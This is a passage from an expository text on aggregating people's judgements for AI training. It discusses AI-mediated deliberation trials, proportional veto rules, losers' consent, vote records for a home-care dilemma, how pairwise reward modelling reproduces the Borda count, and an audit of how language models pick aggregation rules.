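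5. Each person writes a private critique of it. The system drafts revised statements, and the people rank those.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the trials. In one trial, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a group member trained for the task and offered a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on the system's ability to work in seconds.

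More strikingly, opinions converged. In one set of trials, all members were on the same side of the question in 22.8 percent of groups before the discussion and 38.6 percent afterwards. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement didn't rise. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation itself, whether by a human or a machine.

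The system gave weight to minority opinions as well as majority ones. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. People's own positions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Agreement that Britain should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39 to 51 percent, but views on Brexit didn't change.

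*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim for it. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". This works for a statement about the voting age, which can set out both sides, but less well for the home-care case, because the AI can't both tell the family and keep the secret.

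### Persuasion, vague wording and giving in

People can come to support the same response because they have changed their minds, because they understand the words differently, or because they have stopped arguing.

In the Habermas Machine trials, changed minds seem to explain only part of the agreement. Participants said that their view had not changed in 60.3 percent of rounds, yet in 66.6 percent they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of what they now thought. So at least 27 percent of the time, a participant preferred the group's statement while reporting no change of view. The statement may have expressed the participant's opinion better than the original text did, or it may have been broad enough to fit several opinions. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say that the statements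 were informative in small groups but warn that the same method might produce "short, bland statements" in large ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables in stages, so that people can check the statements at every level.

Option B has this weakness too. Suppose that 90 of the 100 voters accept "tell the doctor only if the danger grows", but 45 of them think the danger has grown after two missed doses and the other 45 think it has grown only when the patient collapses. They have agreed on the wording, but the AI still has to decide when to tell the doctor. The organiser can detect this kind of disagreement by asking the same voters about specific cases, such as two missed doses, a week without tablets, or a fall.

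Checking whether participants simply gave in requires a different test. In earlier experiments, models abandoned correct answers under pressure, and Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that their personas often polished the first speaker's answer instead of proposing their own. Having each persona draft an answer independently before the discussion raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. For a moral question, the organiser can hold a secret ballot after the apparent consensus. If 20 people who said they accepted B vote privately for C, they had agreed out of politeness or tiredness.

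A voter who has really been persuaded to favour B should pass both tests. She will choose B in private, apply it to new cases and be able to say what changed her mind. The Habermas Machine already avoids some of the pressure by collecting opinions and critiques in private, but a participant who wants to finish can still endorse whatever statement it returns.

### Limiting how large a group can object

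Unanimity gives every individual a veto over everything. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, would give each group a veto in proportion to its size, using an idea that Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s. A group can block an option if all its members prefer enough of the alternatives to it, where "enough" means:

share of voters in the group + share of options they all prefer > 1

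So 30 percent of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70 percent of the possible statements to it. The options that no group can block form the "proportional veto core". In the 40-35-25 profile, where each option is a third of the list, the strongest objections are:

| Option | Strongest objection | Sum | Excess over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell the family | 60 voters prefer both other options | 0.60 + 0.67 = 1.27 | 0.27 |
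| B: urge, then tell the doctor | 40 voters prefer A | 0.40 + 0.33 = 0.73 | None |
| C: keep the secret | 40 voters prefer both other options | 0.40 + 0.67 = 1.07 | 0.07 |

Only B is in the core. Chooi and colleagues call the excess an option's critical epsilon. It is roughly the share of voters one would have to ignore in every objecting group so that no group could block the option, so a lower number means better common ground. When the list of options is finite and every option has equal weight, the core always contains at least one option, so the organiser doesn't need a default.

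Chooi and colleagues think the Schulze method is the wrong choice for the Habermas Machine because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. For example, a model might draft 99 neutral statements, which the voters consider interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins under Schulze. Under the veto rule, a small group can block the insult because its members all prefer the other 99 percent of the drafts to it.

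They also describe a simple procedure for finding an option close to the core. The organiser collects many statements, picks a voter at random, removes that voter's least favourite, and repeats this until one statement is left. To guarantee with 95 percent probability that the critical epsilon is at most 0.1, their formula requires about 10,800 statements, and no human voter will read through thousands of statements to find the worst.

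Much smaller samples worked in simulations. The researchers had GPT-5 mini write 100 statements on each topic and rank them as 100 different personas would. Each method then chose a statement using only 20 personas' rankings of 20 statements. On abortion, the average critical epsilon (lower is better) was 0.0008 for a veto method, 0.0075 for Borda, 0.0108 for Schulze, 0.0203 for instant runoff and 0.0865 for plurality. A statement picked at random averaged 0.0609. Plurality did worse than random choice on all six topics.

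A veto method predictably does best on a measure based on vetoes. Schulze's average means that one would have to ignore only about 1 percent of the voters, so the objection to it concerns rare bad cases more than typical ones. The comparison counts more heavily against plurality and against simply asking a language model for common ground. The statements GPT wrote on abortion after reading the 20 samples didn't adapt well to the electorate. They averaged 0.0055 with a mixed electorate but 0.2313 with conservative personas only.

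The biggest difficulty is deciding what counts as the full range of options. If a model drafts the options and writes some version of A, "tell the family", 90 percent of the time, and B and C 5 percent of the time each, the 40 supporters of A now prefer 90 percent of the drafts to B. Since 0.40 + 0.90 is more than 1, they can block B, and they can block C in the same way. The 60 voters who rank A last prefer only 10 percent of the drafts to A, so they can't block it. A is then the only option in the core. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the voters must find the source of the options acceptable, but this means the voters have to agree on a source before they can start looking for an option they agree on.

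### When losers accept the result

One reason for seeking consensus is that people who lose a majority vote may reject the result. Political scientists call the losers' acceptance of a result "losers' consent". In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an organiser can increase it without changing the decision. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, including a $30 hourly minimum wage. Every participant then saw a decision that went against their vote.

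An AI first interviewed about half of the participants for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. About half saw a chart of other participants, arranged by how strongly an AI predicted they would support the proposal, and could hear them describe the experiences behind their views. The researchers assigned these two treatments independently, so some people received both and some neither.

The chart increased trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the group had reached it by 0.77. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Support for the policies didn't measurably change, and one participant said after hearing other people's stories, "I still disagree". These results suggest that people can accept a decision without agreeing with it, and that a majority vote with good explanations could secure some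 of the acceptance that consensus is supposed to bring.

The interview made people feel more heard, but the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among those interviewed, compared with 0.71 among those who were not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed participants felt more invested and took the loss harder. The patient's daughter might react the same way if an organiser interviewed her at length and then overruled her.

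The researchers fixed each decision in advance so that every participant would lose, and selected the profiles on the chart to match it. Trust still rose, so an organiser who had rigged the home-care vote could use the same display to make the result more acceptable. The participants also gave up nothing by accepting the decision, since no employer was going to act on it, whereas the daughter, if she loses, may first hear about the tablets from a hospital.

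## Recording the preferred response

Suppose the organiser of the home-care vote compares the options in the 40-35-25 profile two at a time, finds that B wins, and stores only the line "Preferred response: B". A developer who reads that line a year later can't tell whether B was the first choice of all 100 voters or only 25. If a hospital then forbids the AI to contact doctors, B is no longer possible, and the developer can't tell which of the other options the voters preferred. Their rankings showed that C beats A by 60 to 40, but the organiser didn't keep them.

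### A full record of the medication vote

Here is an invented example of a fuller record. As in the discussion of weights, language models cast the 40 ballots for telling the family, and people cast the other 60.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario, as voters read it | "An AI system helps to look after a patient at home. The patient is competent to make medical decisions and is secretly skipping medication. The patient asks the AI not to tell the family. What should the developer program the AI to do?" |
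| Options | A: tell the family now. B: urge the patient to take the medication, and tell the doctor only if the danger grows. C: keep the confidence. |
| Order | Rotated, so that each option came first on about a third of the ballots |
| Electorate and weights | 60 people (15 patients, 15 relatives, 10 nurses, 20 members of the public) and 40 runs of one language model; each ballot counts once |
| Ballot | Secret ranking of all three options, with no discussion beforehand; voters could abstain |
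| Totals | A-B-C: 40 (all machine). C-B-A: 35 (all human). B-C-A: 25 (all human). Abstentions: none |
| Rule | The option that beats both others head to head; if there is none, the Borda count |
| Threshold | More than half the ballots in each comparison |
| Tie-break | The option that reveals less |
| Result | B, by 60 to 40 over A and 65 to 35 over C |
| Main reasons for B | It gives the patient a chance to reconsider and still allows for an emergency |
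| Dissent | 35 of the 60 people preferred C to B, mostly because B lets the AI decide when to break the confidence |
| Dates | Rule fixed on 1 September 2026; voting from 14 to 18 September |
| Model version | Exact name and version, full instructions, and the setting that controls randomness |
| Review | After one year, or earlier on the grounds listed with the record |

The totals matter most here because they are recorded separately for people and machines. Among the 60 people, C beats B by 35 to 25, so B wins overall only because of 40 runs of one model. A reader who thinks those runs should count as one vote can recount the ballots and find that C wins. Combined totals would have hidden this because they don't show whose ballots put A first.

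The record should include the model version, because a company can change a model without changing its name, and then nobody can repeat the vote with the same version. Recording reasons helps people check the result. Zohny, for example, used ADEPT's logs to trace false citations. The organiser can store the complete ballots even if she publishes only the totals.

### One label or a distribution

In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) built a collection of moral judgements that records individual votes as well as the overall verdict. They took 32,766 anecdotes from the Reddit forum that Sachdeva and van Nuenen later used for their debates. Commenters on the forum say who was in the wrong, choosing from the same five verdicts as the models in those debates. The collection has 626,714 of these judgements, with a median of eight per anecdote.

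Each anecdote has a label, which is its most common verdict, and a score for every verdict. In one anecdote, the author tells a salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and shuts the door. All seven commenters sided with the author, but the label would have been the same if they had split four to three in the author's favor.

People on the forum sometimes edit their stories after seeing the comments. To recover what the voters had read, Lourie and colleagues used copies of the original text that a bot had saved, and discarded any story without one. They counted only direct replies to the story, to make the judgements more relevant and independent.

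They then tested whether training on vote shares, rather than only the majority verdict, helps a model predict people's judgements. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, each way. Their measure, cross-entropy, penalises a model for giving a low probability to answers that people gave, so lower is better. Training on vote shares improved RoBERTa from 1.043 to 1.027 and BERT from 1.081 to 1.053. These gains are small, given that the researchers estimated the best possible score at 0.735, and both models are old.

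RoBERTa performed slightly worse when trained on every vote as a separate example than when trained on majority verdicts. Lourie and colleagues suspect that a few anecdotes with thousands of extra votes dominated the training. An organiser can avoid this by storing every vote but giving each scenario equal weight in training.

The number of votes matters as well as the percentage. An even split has a margin of error of about 35 percentage points among eight commenters, but only about 10 among 100. A model's prediction of 50 percent could likewise mean that half the community will blame the author, or that either everybody or nobody will and the model can't predict which. Lourie and colleagues therefore trained some versions of their model to predict a range of possible splits. They also warn that a split on this forum describes the people who comment there, so it may be a poor guide to another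 community.

### Keeping a split and reopening a record

A close vote doesn't always mean the voters really disagree. Half the home-care voters may have assumed that missing a few tablets is harmless, and the other half that it could be fatal. In that case, the organiser should state the danger and hold the vote again, or record one response for each level of danger. If the result changes a lot with a new sample of voters, she needs more votes.

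She should record the split if it persists among voters who have the same facts and understand the options the same way. An AI that only gives advice can then describe both positions and how much support each has. The home-care AI has to act, so its record needs a single response alongside the split. The developers could use the split to decide how readily the AI should consult a nurse, for example more often where voters were divided than where 95 percent agreed.

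The organiser also needs to say in advance who can reopen the record and on what grounds. Good grounds would include a counting error, new evidence about the medication, or the discovery that the electorate left out people the decision affects. Losing the vote should not be enough, because the losing side could then demand new votes until it won.

If the rankings are on file, anybody can remove an option or change the machines' weight and simply recount. A new option needs a new vote because nobody has ranked it, and so does new evidence that might change people's minds. After a recount or a new vote, the organiser should add the result to the old record, with a date and a reason, rather than overwrite it. She should also list the models that developers have trained on the record, because those models stay the same when the record is corrected.

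### How training on pairs reproduces Borda

Developers can turn rankings into training data by breaking them into pairs. A ballot that ranks A, B, C becomes three comparisons: A over B, A over C, and B over C. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each option a reward *r*. In the standard version, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted share of voters who prefer A to B is

σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵗ)

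Equal rewards give a prediction of 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 percent.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted in this way ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count. They assumed unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs, and a model that can give any option any reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the main step to much older work by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof, which readers can follow using the 60-to-40 profile.

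In that profile, 60 voters rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A. The table gives the share of voters who prefer the option in each row to the option in each column.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell the family | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B: urge, then tell the doctor | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C: keep the secret | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

The sums are the Borda totals of 120, 140 and 40, divided by 100.

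Training adjusts the rewards until no small change would improve the fit. By calculus, that happens when each option's predicted shares add up to the same sum as its actual shares. For A, this means

σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) + σ(*r*(A) − *r*(C)) = 1.2

and the corresponding sums for B and C are 1.4 and 0.4. To compare the three rewards, define one function for all of them:

*f*(*t*) = σ(*t* − *r*(A)) + σ(*t* − *r*(B)) + σ(*t* − *r*(C))

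At an option's own reward, one of the three terms is σ(0), or one half. So *f* equals 1.7 at A's reward, 1.9 at B's and 0.9 at C's. Because *f* always rises with *t*, training must give B the highest reward and C the lowest, although 60 percent of voters put A first.

Solving the equations with C's reward set at 0 gives about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. With these rewards, the model predicts that 58 percent of voters prefer B to A, but 60 percent actually prefer A. This prediction is wrong because the model has to place all three options on one scale. B's reward ends up higher than A's because everybody prefers B to C, while only 60 percent prefer A to C.

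The next stage of training can turn this small lead into near-certainty. Developers train the language model to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, each option's new probability is proportional to

old probability × exp(β × reward)

where a higher β means a weaker penalty. If the three options start out equally likely and β is 1, the AI chooses B 51 percent of the time, A 38 percent and C 11 percent. If β is 10, it chooses B about 95 percent of the time. With no penalty at all, it always chooses the Borda winner, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) criticises this because a model that always gives one answer can't reflect a lack of consensus.

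### When the equivalence fails

The result can change if voters compare some pairs more often than others. In the 60-to-40 profile, A and B get equal rewards if voters compare them twice as often as each of the other pairs, and A comes first if voters compare them more often than that. An organiser who has voters compare the most closely contested pair more often, which seems a sensible use of their time, could therefore change the winner.

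Often a language model writes the responses that people compare. Halpern and colleagues handle this case by counting each response's wins against the mixture of responses that developers sample. If developers draw both responses in every pair from that mixture, B beats A only when C makes up more than a fifth of it. Nobody in this profile puts C first, but whether the AI tells the family depends on how often the language model writes C. Paraphrases of C increase its share. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, but somebody still has to define how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies. The range of responses can also shift, because the model changes as developers collect data, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out.

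Copies can also help an option win when samples are small. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines websites that rank AI models by showing people two answers at a time. It proves that a company can improve its chance of first place by entering several copies of one model, even when every pair gets the same number of votes and all the voters share the same underlying preferences. Each copy collects its own votes, so one may score higher by chance. Several versions of "tell the family" would have the same advantage if each got only a few votes.

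Real reward models can't set each option's reward independently, because they calculate all rewards from features of the text with one shared formula. A formula that uses only how much the AI discloses, like the one in the discussion of Moral Machine data, cannot put B first. When fitted to the 60-to-40 ballots, it puts A first. Halpern and colleagues also report a proof by Luise Ge and others that a reward model of this kind can score one response above another even when every voter prefers the second.

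The equivalence also fails if developers store only the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems do this, treating the size of the majority as noise. The reward model then ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win, as Copeland's rule does. In the 60-to-40 profile, A wins both of its contests, so the AI learns to choose A. It would have learned to choose B if the developers had kept the vote shares.

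### When the record omits the question

Siththaranjan and colleagues also examined what happens when the data omit something that affected people's judgements. In their example, a company asks high school students to rate a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of the students are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. The data record neither the students' incomes nor the strength of their preferences, so the reward model learns to leave the grants out, even though mentioning them would help the students who need them far more than it would inconvenience the others.

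Their experiment used a set of comparisons published by Anthropic. For half of them, raters had chosen the more helpful of two responses, and for the other half, the less harmful. The researchers trained a reward model on both halves, without labels showing which question the raters had answered. They tested it on prompts designed to get a chatbot to give a harmful answer. The model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 percent of these prompts, compared with 3.7 percent for a model trained only on judgements of harm. But the model trained only on harm did no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

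The researchers then trained a reward model to produce a range of scores, which tends to be wider where the raters' judgements conflict. When they compared responses by the lowest score in each range, the harmful answer won for only 13.4 percent of prompts. Accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. This method is useful when nobody wrote down what the raters were asked, but the organiser of a vote can keep the question with the ballots.

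### Training losses for other voting rules

Developers who want a different voting rule can change the loss, the formula whose value training minimizes. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed losses for two rules, Copeland's and Kemeny's. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements, where a disagreement is one voter ordering one pair of options differently from the ranking. For the 60-to-40 profile, the ranking A, B, C has 80 disagreements, 40 over A and B and 40 over A and C. The ranking B, A, C has 100. Kemeny's rule therefore puts A first, and so does Copeland's.

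Ordinary training relies on measuring whether a small change in the rewards is an improvement, so it can't use a direct count of disagreements, which stays the same until two options swap places and then jumps. An and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth curve, which they then make steeper. They prove that as the curve approaches a jump, the rankings with the smallest loss approach the Kemeny ranking, or the closest ranking to it that the reward model can represent. The proof covers the whole ranking, but it doesn't show that training will find it. A steep curve makes finding it harder, because training then does almost nothing to correct a pair that the model has badly wrong.

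Their results for Copeland's rule are weaker. They prove that for any single pair, the loss is smallest when the majority's choice has the higher reward. But a reward model has to fit all the pairs at once, and if the majorities form a cycle, no set of rewards can match them all. They also prove that a score calculated from the fitted rewards approaches a count of wins minus losses. But these wins are determined by the fitted rewards rather than the ballots, so the proof doesn't establish that the final ranking is Copeland's. In fact, as the loss approaches a step function and the penalty that keeps the rewards small goes to zero, every disagreement with a voter adds the same amount to the loss, which is Kemeny's criterion.

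An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences among five, seven or nine options, with one adjustable number per option. The Kemeny loss came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than standard training did. The Copeland loss found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority but gave inconsistent results when the options were nearly tied. The researchers didn't train a language model or use human votes, so the tests show how the losses behave but not whether they would produce a better assistant.

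Copeland's and Kemeny's rules still have to break a cycle somewhere. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative, the maximal lottery, which gives each option a probability. It sets the probabilities so that no option is expected to beat a random draw from the lottery. In the 23-voter cycle, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven. With three options in a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives A 27 percent, B 64 percent and C 9 percent. A method called Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery. It wouldn't preserve the disagreement in the 40-35-25 profile, because B beats both other options there and the lottery chooses B every time.

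### Fixing the rule before the count

An organiser who chooses the rule after seeing the 40-35-25 ballots can get any result she likes: A under plurality, B under Borda or C under instant runoff. She can do this without being dishonest, because if she already thinks the family ought to know, plurality will probably seem the natural way to count, and she will find respectable arguments for it. The voters can't tell whether she chose the rule for those arguments or for its result.

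The record therefore includes the date on which she fixed the rule. She has to fix the weights, the threshold, the tie-break and the method of turning the record into training data at the same time, since each can change the winner. In the 60-to-40 profile, vote shares lead to B and majority labels lead to A, so anyone who chooses between the two methods after the vote is also choosing between B and A.

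Even an early date gives little protection if the organiser can guess the ballots. After running a pilot or asking a language model to predict the votes, she could choose a rule that favours the option she prefers. Adopting one rule for a whole series of scenarios before writing any of them would be safer, because a rule that helps her preferred option in one vote may hurt the one she prefers in the next. If the rule turns out to have a serious flaw, she can report the result it gave, explain the flaw and change the rule for later votes.

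### Leaving the rule to a model

It would be convenient to give the ballots to a language model and ask what the group should do. An audit from August 2026 tested what happens then. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models the ratings that two people had assigned to five options and asked for a joint recommendation. In one case, the ratings were:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
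|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total. Option D does best under the least misery rule, which chooses the option whose lowest rating is highest. When the users left the choice of method to the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, while Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

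Du used 1,200 cases in which the two rules disagreed. Half had random ratings from 0 to 10, and half had real ratings from MovieLens, a collection of people's star ratings of films. The prompt either did not specify who should choose the method, instructed the model to choose a reasonable one and explain it briefly, or reserved that choice for the users. The table shows the percentage of the models' recommendations that were for the option with the highest total. Nearly all the other recommendations matched least misery.

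| Model | Random ratings, nothing said | Random ratings, model chooses | Film ratings, nothing said | Film ratings, model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Letting the models choose the method didn't make them agree. Claude and Qwen moved towards the highest total with both kinds of ratings, but GPT moved away from it with random ratings and hardly changed with film ratings. The request for an explanation may have caused some of these shifts, since it wasn't included in the prompt that didn't mention the method.

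When Du told the models which rule to use, they found the right winner in all 1,500 trials. Without that instruction, they differed because the ratings don't determine an answer until somebody chooses a rule, and the models usually chose one without saying that there was a choice. When nothing was said about the method, they gave a single recommendation in 93 to 98 percent of cases. When users reserved the choice for themselves, the models nearly always explained which option each method would favour and asked the users to decide.

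The audit used numerical ratings for two people at a time and included no moral dilemmas, but the same problem arises with the scores that the daughter, the neighbour and the patient gave in the home-care case. Option A has the highest total, 19, while B wins under the least-misery rule because its lowest score, 5, is higher than A's 4 and C's 0. A model asked only to combine the three people's views could choose to tell the family or to talk to the patient first, and either choice would follow from a reasonable rule.

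A model might also answer the same prompt differently a second time. When Du repeated a prompt that left the method open, GPT changed its choice in 8.0 percent of cases, Qwen in 10.0 percent and Claude in 20.4 percent. An organiser who lets a model count the ballots should therefore state the rule in the prompt and store the prompt with the result. A spreadsheet would be safer for a rule as simple as adding up scores.
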